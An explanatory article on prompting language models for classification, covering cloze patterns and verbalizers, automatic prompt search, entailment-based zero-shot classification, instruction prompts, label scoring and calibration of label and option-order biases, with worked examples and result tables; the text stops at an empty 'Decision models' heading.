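# Zero-shot and few-shot prompting: giving language models new tasks as cloze questions and instructions

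## What it means to give a language model a task in words

Zero-shot and few-shot prompting get a language model to perform a task by writing the task down in the model's input, called the prompt. A language model is a program that computes how likely each word is to come next in a text or to fill a gap in it. Its developers train it on books and web pages without a particular task in mind. To find restaurant reviews that mention prices, someone can give the model a review followed by the question "Does the review mention the price?" and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word.

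The older way to build such a system is to collect examples of correct behaviour on one task, train the system to imitate them, and test it on further examples of the same kind. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) called this the dominant approach in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. It uses no description of the task. For the restaurant reviews, people would have to label a large number by hand, and start again when the question changed. Much of the research on prompting is about how far a written description can replace those labels.

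### Probabilities over tokens

Before a model processes a text, a program cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a survey, gives the example of "scrolling", which becomes "scroll" and "##ing" in the vocabulary of BERT, a Google model from 2018. That vocabulary has 30,000 tokens, and the vocabulary of GPT-2, which OpenAI built a year later, has 50,257. For a given position in the text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities are all positive and add up to one.

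Training on a large body of text pushes a model's probabilities towards ordinary usage, in which "Please pass the" is more likely to continue with "salt" than with "sodium chloride" or "blowtorch". Gibbs (1976), in *The Cloze Procedure as a Testing and Teaching Device*, takes this example from a 1953 article by Wilson Taylor.

A left-to-right model computes the probability of each token from the tokens before it and from nothing else. The probability of a whole text of n tokens is then a product:

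p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". Such a model can also write. A program picks a likely next token, appends it to the text and repeats the step. GPT-2 works this way, and so do the chat models of today.

A masked model fills a gap using the words on both sides of it. BERT is the best-known example. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the tokens in each training sequence at random, replaced most of them with a mask marker, and trained the model to predict the original tokens. Tokens have to be hidden because a model with access to both sides could otherwise copy the word it has to predict. In "The soup was ___, so we sent it back", the words after the gap make "delicious" improbable, and a masked model can use them directly. With a left-to-right model, a program has to insert each candidate word in turn, have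 the model compute the probability of the word and the rest of the sentence, and keep the candidate with the highest result.

### Why ten labelled examples are too few

Researchers usually turn a language model into a classifier by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on labelled examples of one task. BERT condenses each input into a list of numbers, 768 in the smaller version and 1,024 in the larger. To make it a classifier, Devlin and colleagues added only an output layer, which holds one row of weights for each class. Multiplying the list by a row gives the score of that class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Fine-tuning adjusts the new weights and all the old ones together. This is a case of transfer, the reuse of what a model has learned in one kind of training for a different task. BERT set records on eleven language tasks this way.

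The new layer is the weak spot. For a five-star rating scale and the larger BERT, it contains 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 weights, which start as random numbers. The model's training on ordinary text has already shaped its predictions for the words "terrible" and "great", but nothing connects the layer's first row to "terrible" or its fifth to "great". The labelled examples have to supply all of the classes' meaning. Devlin and colleagues found the larger BERT sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they fine-tuned it several times from different starting weights and kept the best run.

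The method fails outright with ten examples. In *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, Schick and Schütze (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on four English datasets. The first three tasks were to predict the star rating of a Yelp review, the topic of a news story and the topic of a question on Yahoo. The fourth dataset, MNLI, tests natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "Mia hates pie" contradicts "Mia likes pie". The figures below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over repeated runs.

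| Dataset | Classes | Random guessing | 10 examples | 100 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp ratings | 5 | 20 | 21.1 | 53.0 | 63.0 |
| AG's News | 4 | 25 | 25.0 | 86.0 | 86.9 |
| Yahoo Questions | 10 | 10 | 10.1 | 62.9 | 70.5 |
| MNLI | 3 | 33 | 34.2 | 47.9 | 73.1 |

A hundred examples were enough for classifying news by subject but not for natural language inference. Even with a thousand, one of the three MNLI runs went so badly that Schick and Schütze left it out of the average.

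A few labelled examples can leave a task ambiguous even for a person, as three short reviews from the same paper show. Suppose that "This was the best pizza I've ever had." has label A and "You can get better sushi for half the price." has label B. A person asked to label a third review, "Pizza was average. Not worth the price.", could argue for A because it is about pizza like the first, or for B because it is unfavourable like the second. Once someone adds that the task is to find the reviews that say something about prices, the answer is B. More labelled reviews would eventually have made the task clear too, but describing it in a sentence takes much less work.

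A description in the prompt can also remove the need for a new output layer, because the answer can be an ordinary word whose probability the model already computes. A model performs a task zero-shot when it has only the description and no labelled examples. In the few-shot case, a handful of labelled examples is available, and developers can use them in two ways. They can put the examples in the prompt as demonstrations, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, or train the model on them, which changes the weights. Schick and Schütze's pattern-exploiting training uses the second approach, combining a few labelled examples with a description.

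### Accuracy and macro-F1

Accuracy can be misleading when one class is much more common than the others. If 10 of 100 reviews mention the price, a classifier that always answers "no" is right 90 times but finds none of the 10. A second classifier that flags 16 reviews, 8 of them correctly, is also right 90 times, but it is far more useful because it finds 8 of the 10.

The F1 score distinguishes the two classifiers. For each class, precision is the share of reviews assigned to the class that belong to it, and recall is the share of the class's reviews that the classifier finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For the class "mentions the price", the second classifier has a precision of 8/16 = 0.50 and a recall of 8/10 = 0.80, so its F1 is 0.62. For the other class, its precision is 82/84 and its recall is 82/90, so its F1 is 0.94. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of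 the classes' F1 scores, here 0.78, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The classifier that always answers "no" has an F1 of 0 for the class it never finds and 0.95 for the other, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.47.

### From the cloze test to GPT-2

Taylor introduced the cloze procedure in 1953 to measure how readable a text is. *Seventy Years of Cloze Testing* (Špetla and Foltýnek, 2026) describes its standard form, in which a researcher takes a passage of around 300 words, deletes words at a regular interval, such as every fifth or seventh, and asks people to restore them. Only the original word counts as correct. The share of readers who restore a word indicates how predictable it is, as does the probability a language model assigns to it. Teachers soon used the procedure to test readers, and critics objected that people can fill gaps from the neighbouring words without following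 the text as a whole. Špetla and Foltýnek count at least 16 studies of that objection, all but three of which found that success depends on context beyond the sentence. Devlin and colleagues name Taylor's test as the inspiration for BERT's training, though they used the gaps only to prepare a model for fine-tuning.

In 2018, the same year as BERT, *The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues) put the task itself into words. It rewrote ten tasks as question answering, including summarisation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference. Translation became the question "What is the translation from English to German?" with the English sentence as context. One network learned all ten tasks with no task-specific components. Without further training, it classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative with 82.1% accuracy and Yelp reviews with 80.8%. On SNLI, an inference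 dataset it had not trained on, it reached 62%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Replacing "positive" and "negative" in the question with "happy" and "angry" reduced performance only slightly, since the network had learned to copy its answer from the question. This was transfer to new datasets more than to new tasks, because the training data had included 6,920 labelled film reviews and 392,702 labelled inference pairs. Fine-tuning on SNLI raised accuracy there from 62% to 87%.

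Radford and colleagues used no labelled training data. They pointed out that ordinary web pages already contain tasks in words together with the answers, such as a French sentence followed by "which translates as" and the English. They speculated that a large enough left-to-right model would learn such tasks by getting better at predicting the next token. So they trained GPT-2, with 1.5 billion adjustable weights, on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had rated well. In its announcement of the model, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI used "zero-shot" to mean that GPT-2 had not trained on data specific to any of the test tasks. GPT-2 did best on tasks close to plain word prediction. On a cloze test made from children's books, with ten candidate words for each gap, it chose the right common noun 93.3% of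 the time, against 96% for people. Its results were much weaker on tasks less like word prediction. In the table, F1 measures the overlap in words between an answer and the reference answers, and ROUGE and BLEU measure something similar for summaries and translations.

| Task | What the prompt contained | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | The passage, the conversation so far and the cue "A:" | 55 F1 | People: 89 |
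| Summarising news | The article and the cue "TL;DR:" | 21.4 ROUGE | Three random sentences: 21.0; best trained system: 32.8 |
| English to French | Example pairs and the new sentence | 5 BLEU | Word-by-word substitution: slightly better |
| French to English | Example pairs and the new sentence | 11.5 BLEU | Best system trained without paired translations: 33.5 |
| Factual questions | Example questions with answers, and the new question | 4.1% right | Systems that search documents: 30 to 50% |

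On questions about a passage, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had learned from more than 127,000 questions and answers. Some of this success was shallow. Radford and colleagues noticed that GPT-2 often answered a "who" question with just any name from the passage, and critics of the cloze test had suspected human readers of similar shortcuts. GPT-2's summaries were hardly better than sentences drawn at random. But removing "TL;DR:", an internet abbreviation that introduces a summary, lowered the score by 6.4 points, which is good evidence that a few characters of text can switch a model to a task. The translation and factual-question tests were not strictly zero-shot, because their prompts included demonstrations. Model size also mattered, as the smallest of the four models that the team trained answered no more than 1% of the factual questions correctly. Radford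 and colleagues concluded that zero-shot performance was "still far from use-able" in practice.

In 2026, people ordinarily use language models by instructing them in plain words, for example to translate a paragraph or summarise an article. Two developments did much to bring this about. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 showed how much a few demonstrations in the prompt can improve results, and a year later Google created FLAN by further training a language model on many tasks phrased as instructions. Developers still use fine-tuned masked models for classification, alongside decision models, which estimate how likely each permitted answer to a question is to be right.

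## Writing the task as a cloze question or an instruction

A masked model can classify texts without a new output layer if a developer decides where the gap goes and which words count as answers. Schick and Schütze call these two choices the pattern and the verbalizer. A pattern is a function P that turns an input x into a cloze question P(x), a text with exactly one gap. A verbalizer is a function v that assigns to each class l a different word v(l) from the model's vocabulary.

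Take the review "Best pizza ever!" and a pattern that adds "It was ___." to the end. The cloze question is "Best pizza ever! It was ___." The verbalizer maps the class "positive" to "great" and the class "negative" to "terrible". For every word w in its vocabulary, the model M computes a raw score M(w | P(x)) for the gap. The score of a class is the score of its word:

s(l | x) = M(v(l) | P(x))

Softmax then turns the class scores into probabilities:

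q(l | x) = exp(s(l | x)) / Σ exp(s(l′ | x))

where the sum runs over all classes l′. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "great" scores 2.1 and "terrible" scores 0.4. Since e^2.1 is about 8.17 and e^0.4 about 1.49, the probability of "positive" is 8.17 / (8.17 + 1.49), or about 0.85, and that of "negative" is about 0.15.

The calculation ignores all other words, even "delicious", which may be the most likely word for the gap but doesn't stand for either class. If "great" has 5.5% of the probability over the whole vocabulary and "terrible" has 1%, the result is the same 0.85, because 5.5 / 6.5 is about 0.85. The class probabilities therefore add up to one even if neither word fits the text. They also depend on how common the words are in general, so researchers often apply bias correction, which adjusts for the model's preference for some answers regardless of the input.

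### Hand-written patterns and the gap between them

Schick and Schütze wrote several patterns for each of their datasets. The table has all four for Yelp, three of the six for AG's News and one of the two for natural language inference.

| Dataset | Patterns | Words for the classes |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp ratings | "It was ___. *review*"; "Just ___! *review*"; "*review*. All in all, it was ___."; "*review* In summary, the restaurant is ___." | terrible, bad, okay, good, great |
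| AG's News | "*headline* ( ___ ) *body*"; "*headline* *body* ( ___ )"; "___ News: *headline* *body*" | World, Sports, Business, Tech |
| MNLI (inference) | "*first sentence*? ___, *second sentence*" | Yes (entailment), No (contradiction), Maybe (neither) |

The inference pattern turns two sentences into a short exchange. In "Mia likes pie? ___, Mia hates pie.", the blank should be filled with "No", which stands for contradiction. A second verbalizer uses "Right", "Wrong" and "Maybe". The paper prints the labels for "Yes" and "No" the wrong way round, but the follow-up, *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (Schick and Schütze, 2020), uses the mapping in the table. The Yahoo patterns are the AG's News patterns with "Question" in place of "News", and words such as "Health" and "Sports" stand for the ten classes.

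All of these patterns look reasonable, and a person would have trouble saying which is best. Their results with an untrained RoBERTa, in percent of correct answers, are far apart:

| Dataset | Average pattern | Best pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp ratings | 33.8 | 40.8 |
| AG's News | 69.5 | 79.4 |
| Yahoo Questions | 44.0 | 56.4 |
| MNLI | 39.1 | 43.8 |

Even the average pattern did better than ordinary fine-tuning on ten labelled examples, which was barely better than guessing. But the best pattern was more accurate than the average one, by about 10 percentage points on the news stories and over 12 on Yahoo.

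Schick and Schütze used the answers in the test set to find the pattern reported in the best-pattern column. A developer with only unlabelled reviews can't rank the patterns this way, and a small labelled sample ranks them only roughly. On 100 reviews, chance alone typically shifts a measured accuracy of about 40% by 5 points either way, so the sample can easily favour the wrong pattern. Schick and Schütze's solution was to train with all the patterns and combine the results.

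The same problem affects questions about facts. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, pointed out that a model may fail on "Obama is a ___ by profession" and succeed on "Obama worked as a ___". They collected alternative wordings by searching text and by paraphrasing, then combined the answers, which raised accuracy on a set of factual cloze questions from 31.1% to 39.6%. A model's failure on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

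### Choosing the label words

A good label word has to express the class, fit the gap grammatically and be a single token that appeared often in the model's training data. Some classes have no such word. The fourth category of AG's News is "Science/Tech", and "Tech" covers only half of it. *Automatically Identifying Words That Can Serve as Labels for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Schick, Schmid and Schütze, 2020) allowed several words per class and averaged their raw scores, so that "Science" and "Tech" can both represent the category.

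Much of the method's benefit depends on the words chosen to represent each class. When Schick and colleagues trained models through cloze questions on 50 labelled examples, average accuracy over the four datasets was 69.1% with hand-picked words and 57.2% with ten random words per class. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 56.3%.

A label may also be longer than one token. Suppose a vocabulary splits "terrible" into "terri" and "ble". In *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, Schick and Schütze gave such a word one gap per token and filled in the word's most probable token first. In "It was ___ ___.", the model might assign 0.02 to "terri" in the first gap and 0.30 to "ble" in the second. The program inserts "ble" and runs the model again. If "terri" now has probability 0.10, the score of "terrible" is 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03. "Great" needs only one gap, so its score comes from a different cloze question.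 The class scores therefore no longer add up to one, but the program can still pick the highest.

With some labelled examples, a program can choose the word for each class. It can't try every verbalizer, because ten classes and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allow about 10^47 of them. Schick and colleagues therefore searched for each class separately, looking for a word that distinguishes its examples from all the others. They first tried to maximise the likelihood of the labels, but this failed. Any particular word has a probability close to zero in almost any gap, so the probability of its absence is always close to one, and the examples of the other classes have almost no influence. The search therefore returned words that are likely whatever the class. For Yahoo's "Health" it found "Your", "the" and "reader", and it found much the same words for "Sports".

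A likelihood ratio solved this. If q is the probability of a word in the gap, the program computes log(q / (1 − q)), averages it over the examples of the class, and subtracts the average over all other examples, so the word's general frequency cancels out. With five examples per class, the search found "Linux", "hardware" and "software" for computers and "health" and "clinical" for health. It did worse on natural language inference. The words for contradiction included "but", "yet" and "whereas", which make sense, but those for the neutral class included "she", "he" and "god". With the words the search found, average accuracy after training on 50 examples was 66.4%, 2.7 points lower than with hand-picked words.

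In *Label-Aware Automatic Verbalizer for Few-Shot Text Classification*, Thaminkaew, Lertvittayakumjorn and Vateekul (2023) started with a hand-picked word and added "and", because a model tends to fill the blank in a phrase like "terrible and ___" with a related word. Their method beat earlier automatic verbalizers on five datasets in five languages.

### Prompts that a program finds

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, automated the rest of the prompt as well. Their template contains the input, a few extra tokens that are the same for every input, and the gap. The extra tokens, called trigger tokens, start out as mask markers, and the program improves them in steps:

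1. It runs the model on a batch of labelled examples and computes the gradient for one trigger token, which indicates how small changes to the token's internal vector would affect the probability of the correct labels.
2. It uses the gradient to estimate, for every word in the vocabulary, how much swapping in that word would help.
3. It tries out the 10 or 100 most promising words on the model and keeps the best.

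Shin and colleagues found label words by training a small classifier on the model's internal vector at the gap, then using it to score the vocabulary. For each class, they added up the probabilities of several words. Using three words per class instead of one raised RoBERTa's accuracy by about 10 points.

The best prompt for judging film reviews with RoBERTa turned the review "a real joy." into "a real joy. atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally ___." With this prompt, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of the test sentences correctly. An earlier, hand-written prompt, "this movie was ___" with "fantastic" or "terrible" as the missing word, reached 85.2%. The difference was larger for BERT, which scored 82.3% with its best prompt and 63.2% with the hand-written one. RoBERTa fine-tuned on the full training set reached 96.7%.

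Such prompts are unreadable because the search replaces one token at a time and selects only for the probability of the correct labels, not for grammar or sense. Some of the words are still related to the task, like "atmosphere" and "dialogue" for films, but others are not. The label words can be just as odd: in one example, "partnership" stood for a positive review and "unconstitutional" for a negative one.

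AutoPrompt gives up the readability that lets someone check what the task is and guess where the model might go wrong. It also needs labelled data, which removes the main attraction of a zero-shot prompt. Shin and colleagues noted that the search is sometimes brittle and that, when one class dominates the training data, the prompts often just make that class more likely. In preliminary tests on paraphrase detection and another inference dataset, neither their hand-written prompts nor the automatic ones did much better than chance.

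Searching for a better prompt may help less with recent models. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) tested DSPy, a software library that optimises prompts automatically, on annotation tasks and found that average accuracy changed by at most 0.5 points.

### Testing each class as a hypothesis

Another way to put a class into words is to write a whole sentence about it. *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* (Yin, Hay and Roth, 2019) turns each class into a hypothesis, such as "this text is about sports", "this text expresses anger" or "the people there need shelter". A BERT model trained on natural language inference then predicts whether the hypothesis follows from the text. The model needs labelled inference data, but no examples of the classification task.

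This removes several restrictions of the cloze question. A class name can have any length, and each class gets its own yes-or-no decision. A message from a disaster area can therefore be labeled as a request for both water and shelter, and if no hypothesis follows from a text, the answer is "none". However, the model must run once per class, so a task with 77 classes takes 77 runs for each text.

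Yin and colleagues combined models trained on three inference datasets. The combination reached 45.7% accuracy on the ten Yahoo topics, close to the 44.0% that Schick and Schütze's patterns later averaged with a larger model. On emotions, its F1 score, weighted by class size, was only 25.2 out of 100. Many of the emotion texts never name the feeling, such as one labeled "fear" about a brother who came home very late from work.

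They also replaced the class names with dictionary definitions, so that "sports" became "an active diversion requiring physical exertion and competition". Accuracy on topics fell from 48.4% to 26.0%. Accepting a class if either its name or its definition followed from the text helped with emotions but not with topics.

Entailment classifiers are still in use, but Aarab (2026), in *BTZSC*, found that they are no longer improving much and that the best rerankers, models built to sort search results by relevance, now do better. For every type of model, Aarab still wrote the classes out as sentences, such as "The overall sentiment within the Amazon product review is positive." Aarab gave language models these sentences as a list of options and took the option with the highest next-token probability as the answer.

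### The same task as an instruction

A model trained to follow instructions doesn't need a gap. For restaurant reviews, a prompt for a present-day model could look like this:

> Decide whether the reviewer was satisfied with the restaurant overall.
>
> Choose one label: positive, negative or unclear.
>
> Positive: the reviewer was satisfied overall or recommends the restaurant.
> Negative: the reviewer was dissatisfied overall or advises against the restaurant.
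> Unclear: the text contains no overall judgement or is not about a restaurant.
>
> If the review contains both praise and complaints, go by the reviewer's own conclusion. If the reviewer doesn't give one, choose "unclear".
>
> Reply only with JSON in this form: {"label": "positive"}
>
> Review: Great pasta, but we waited an hour and won't be back.

Much of this resembles a codebook, the set of rules social scientists write for the people who label their texts. *Introducing HALC* (2025) recommends checking an existing codebook for four components (what to label, how to label it, examples, and the permitted labels) and adding any that are missing. *CALICO* (2026) describes a system that builds such prompts from a codebook automatically and lets users edit them.

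Stating the task keeps the model from doing something else with the text. In *Few-Shot Text Generation with Natural Language Instructions*, Schick and Schütze (2020) gave PEGASUS, a summarization model, an email about a reset bank password. Without an instruction, PEGASUS continued the email. With one, it produced a summary or a subject line, depending on the wording. Once the task is clear, its exact phrasing may matter little. *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) compared versions such as "determine whether the text indicates gratitude" and "classify the text as expressing gratitude or not" on an OpenAI model. The choice of wording changed F1 by an estimated 0.01 at most.

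Listing the options prevents replies like "mostly favourable" or "2 out of 5", which a person would understand but a program can't count. The list serves the same purpose as the verbalizer, except that the labels no longer have to be single tokens.

Defining a label in the prompt keeps the model from applying its everyday meaning when the task uses it differently. RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents in sixteen categories, has a "budget" category that includes check stubs and requests for campaign contributions, which the name doesn't suggest. For this reason, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tests models with three versions of one prompt: one with only the category names, one with definitions based on the collection, and one with dictionary definitions.

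How much definitions help depends on the label names. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared prompts with and without codebook definitions on three collections of political texts, using F1 scores weighted by class size.

| Texts | Categories | Mistral-7B, names only | Mistral-7B, definitions | Llama-3.3-70B, names only | Llama-3.3-70B, definitions |
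|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 8 | 0.665 | 0.658 | 0.664 | 0.652 |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12 | 0.449 | 0.548 | 0.591 | 0.704 |
| Party programmes | 49 | 0.394 | 0.404 | 0.443 | 0.485 |

Definitions added 10 or 11 points for categories of violence, which depend partly on who attacked whom, but did not help with protest categories like "rally" and "march", whose names are already clear. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, the average gain from definitions was 2.2 points. Mishra and colleagues also found that when a definition in the prompt conflicts with a label's usual meaning, models often use the usual meaning.

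Rules for unclear cases prevent the model from labeling borderline texts by a standard the prompt doesn't state. The option "unclear" also gives the model an answer for texts that fit no class, which the softmax over "great" and "terrible" does not. If the codebook contains a "No label" option, CALICO adds explicit guidance on when to choose it.

The best evidence for such rules comes from *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), in which 13 language models and three doctoral students labeled texts from 14 political science studies. The prompts define what counts as a yes, what counts as a no and what is tricky. For "fiscal policy", taxes and deficits count, but monetary policy doesn't. The tricky case is text that discusses the economy without mentioning taxes, spending or any other government measure.

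For one study, on advice to US leaders during Cold War crises, researchers rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the recent models also agreed better with the students, several of them at 0.54 to 0.64. The old instructions had therefore been unclear to people too, and much of the apparent model error came from gaps in the rules. Two small older models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer text. Across the studies, explicit rules improved agreement more than techniques such as assigning the model a role like expert annotator.

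Specifying the output format keeps a program from missing correct answers in the model's replies. The prompt in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* asks for only the category name, in JSON. A program then converts the reply to lower case, replaces spaces with underscores and looks for it among the sixteen category names. Replies that it can't parse, or that name no category on the list, count as errors. Leaving them out would overstate a model's accuracy for someone who needs a label for every document.

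## Reading the answer from the model's probabilities

In label scoring, a program uses the model's probabilities to compute a score for each label and picks the highest, so the result is always one of the allowed labels. The probabilities also show how close the other labels came, which a parser ignores when it reduces the model's reply to one label. The program can score a single word, the whole text of an answer, or a letter that stands for the answer.

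### Words, whole answers and letters

One run of the model over the prompt is enough when each label is a single token, but some categories, such as "card payment not recognised" for support messages, have no one-token name.

A program can score a longer answer y by appending it to the prompt x and multiplying the probabilities of y's tokens. In practice it adds the logarithms of these probabilities to get log p(y | x), because the product gets very small.

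Each token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so longer answers tend to score lower however well they fit. Length normalisation divides the sum by the number of tokens, n:

score(y) = (1/n) × log p(y | x)

Suppose that "refund" has a probability of 0.02, and that "technical problem" consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.01 and 0.60. Without length normalisation, "refund" scores higher, with 0.02 against 0.006. The logarithms of these probabilities are −3.91 and −5.12. Dividing the second by two, its number of tokens, gives −2.56, so "technical problem" now scores higher, because "problem" is easy to predict after "technical" whatever the customer wrote. Length normalisation can therefore favour answers that contain stock phrases. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) nevertheless used per-token scores for most multiple-choice tests in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*,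 the paper that introduced GPT-3.

If the prompt lists the answers as A, B and C and asks for a letter, every answer is one token long and a single run is enough again. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, describe software that reads answers from open models this way. With K options, and p(ℓⱼ) as the probability that the next token is the j-th letter, the program computes

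m = p(ℓ₁) + … + p(ℓ_K)

and divides each letter's probability by m. As with label words, the results add up to one even if m is tiny, which would mean that the model was about to write something else entirely. Zhang and colleagues therefore check m before they look at accuracy. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, m came out as 0.000, because the prompt ended just before a formatting marker that the model writes ahead of its answer. The highest-scoring letters had still looked like plausible answers. Letters also require the model to connect each symbol with the text next to it, and they make the result depend on the order of the list.

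### Generated text and constrained output

The main advantage of letting the model write its answer is that it can work through intermediate steps first. The disadvantages are that the program has to run the model once per generated token, gets no class probabilities, and has to parse the reply.

Constrained output removes the parsing errors. At each step, the program gives zero probability to every token that would break the required format, and the model continues with one of the others. This can change the answer as well as its form. Suppose a model assigns 0.4 to "spam", 0.1 to "not spam" and 0.5 to "not sure", and only the first two are allowed. The most likely first token is "not", with a probability of 0.6. Only "spam" is allowed after "not", so the program returns "not spam", although the model assigned "spam" four times the probability of "not spam".

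*Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) cites earlier research that found such distortions. It also cites work that found that restricting a model to only the answer lowers performance on tasks where writing intermediate steps helps. In models trained to follow instructions, the highest-scoring option can also differ from the answer the model would write. A developer who switches from generated text to label scoring should therefore measure accuracy again.

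### Several ways of saying the same thing

Label scoring can underrate a correct answer because the model also assigns probability to other wordings of it. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. In one of their examples, the question is what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The correct option is "whirlpool bath", but a model will assign much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list. A wrong option such as "puddle" can then score higher than the correct one.

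Their correction compares an answer's probability after the full question with its probability after a short phrase that only sets the kind of text:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(y | x) / p(y | short phrase) ]

PMI, or pointwise mutual information, measures how much more likely one thing becomes in the presence of another. Suppose a model gives the endings "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001 after "The bar closed because", and 0.001 and 0.0001 after "because" alone. "It was crowded" is the more likely ending of the full sentence. But adding "The bar closed" only doubles its probability, while it raises that of "it was 3 AM" tenfold, so "it was 3 AM" has the higher corrected score. A competing synonym lowers an answer's probability after both prompts, and dividing one probability by the other cancels part of that effect.

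Brown and colleagues had already used a similar ratio on three question-answering datasets, with "Answer:" as the short phrase. Holtzman and colleagues tested their ratio on multiple-choice datasets with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of all sizes and found consistent gains over uncorrected scores.

A simpler remedy is to list the options in the prompt, as Google did for many of FLAN's training tasks. This makes the model more likely to use the listed wording. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) found in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that listing the options and adding a single demonstration removed the effect of competing wordings in most cases. Accuracy did not always rise, and for some models both this remedy and the probability corrections lowered it, so competing wordings explain only some of the errors.

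### A preference for some labels whatever the input

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) describes another distortion: language models favor answers that are frequent in their training text. On a dataset with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist". The demonstrations in a prompt can also bias the model toward particular answers.

To measure the preference, Zhao and colleagues replaced the input with text that has no content, such as "N/A" or an empty string, and left the rest of the prompt alone. An unbiased model should then assign the same probability to every class. Suppose it assigns 0.7 to "positive" and 0.3 to "negative", and for a real review it assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The correction divides each probability for the review by the one for the blank input:

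- positive: 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86
- negative: 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33

Dividing both by their sum, 2.19, gives 0.39 and 0.61. The answer changes to "negative" because the review made "positive" less likely than it was with no review.

This correction, which the paper calls contextual calibration, raised the average accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 percentage points and made accuracy vary less from prompt to prompt. It needs no labelled data and only a few extra runs of the model per prompt.

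But a blank input isn't neutral for every task. In natural language inference, both sentences become "N/A", and a sentence follows from itself, so "entailment" is the correct answer. Dividing by its probability would wrongly lower the score for "entailment" on real inputs. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) instead averages the model's probabilities over a batch of real, unlabelled inputs and divides by that average. Across 13 language tasks, this improved results by about 8% for the small version of Google's PaLM 2 model and 6% for the large one.

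Batch correction has its own weakness, because an average over real inputs also reflects how common the classes are. If nine out of ten messages are spam, an accurate model will average about 0.9 for "spam" and 0.1 for "not spam". For a message with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the correction yields 0.31 and 0.69, so the program lets the message through. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method lowers accuracy when the classes are very unequal. To remove only part of the measured preference, they raise the average to the power of 0.75 before dividing.

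The benefit was small in their tests on recent open models. On two tasks with 20 classes each, batch correction added 1.5 and 0.7 points of accuracy after they had corrected for the order of the options. The models and prompts differ too much to compare these gains directly with the 30 points on GPT-3, but a gain that large can't be assumed for a 2026 model without testing it.

### The order of the options

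When a prompt contains a list of options, models are more likely to choose those in some positions than in others. The program controls the order, so it can correct this bias by moving every option through every position and averaging the results. This doesn't require the blank inputs or batches used to correct a general preference for a word.

Suppose a message fits "delivery" slightly better than "refund", with raw scores of 0.4 and 0, and the option listed first gets 1 added to its score. With "refund" first, the scores are 1 for "refund" and 0.4 for "delivery", so "refund" is more likely, with a probability of 0.65. With "delivery" first, the scores are 0 for "refund" and 1.4 for "delivery", so "delivery" is more likely, with a probability of 0.80. The score for "delivery" minus the score for "refund" is −0.6 in the first order and 1.4 in the second. The average is 0.4, which equals the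 difference without the bias and corresponds to a probability of 0.60 for "delivery". Zhang and colleagues average logarithms of probabilities for this reason. Averaging the probabilities would give 0.58.

They tested the method on sorting banking questions and newsgroup posts, each into 20 classes, and on a yes-or-no task about prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to take control of a model. The table shows average percentages over eleven models for the first two tasks and eight for the third.

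| | Banking questions | Newsgroup posts | Prompt injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that change when the list is reversed, one order | 32.8 | 33.4 | 18.0 |
| The same, after averaging over orders | 13.8 | 18.3 | 0.0 |
| Accuracy, one order | 66.5 | 60.9 | 72.0 |
| Accuracy, after averaging over orders | 73.7 | 66.8 | 73.3 |

Averaging raised accuracy for every model on both 20-class tasks, but with two options it raised accuracy for only three of the seven models whose accuracy changed. It made no measurable difference to accuracy on a public benchmark of mixed decisions. Even on the 20-class tasks it didn't remove the bias completely, because an option's position doesn't simply add a fixed amount to its score, and neighbouring options in the prompt can influence each other.

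A task with 20 options requires 20 runs. Zhang and colleagues reduced the number of runs by stopping once the leading option was far enough ahead. On an 18-option task, one model needed an average of 10.6 runs to match the average over all runs in at least 99% of cases. But they couldn't confirm that level of agreement for two of the four combinations of model and task.

### Decision models

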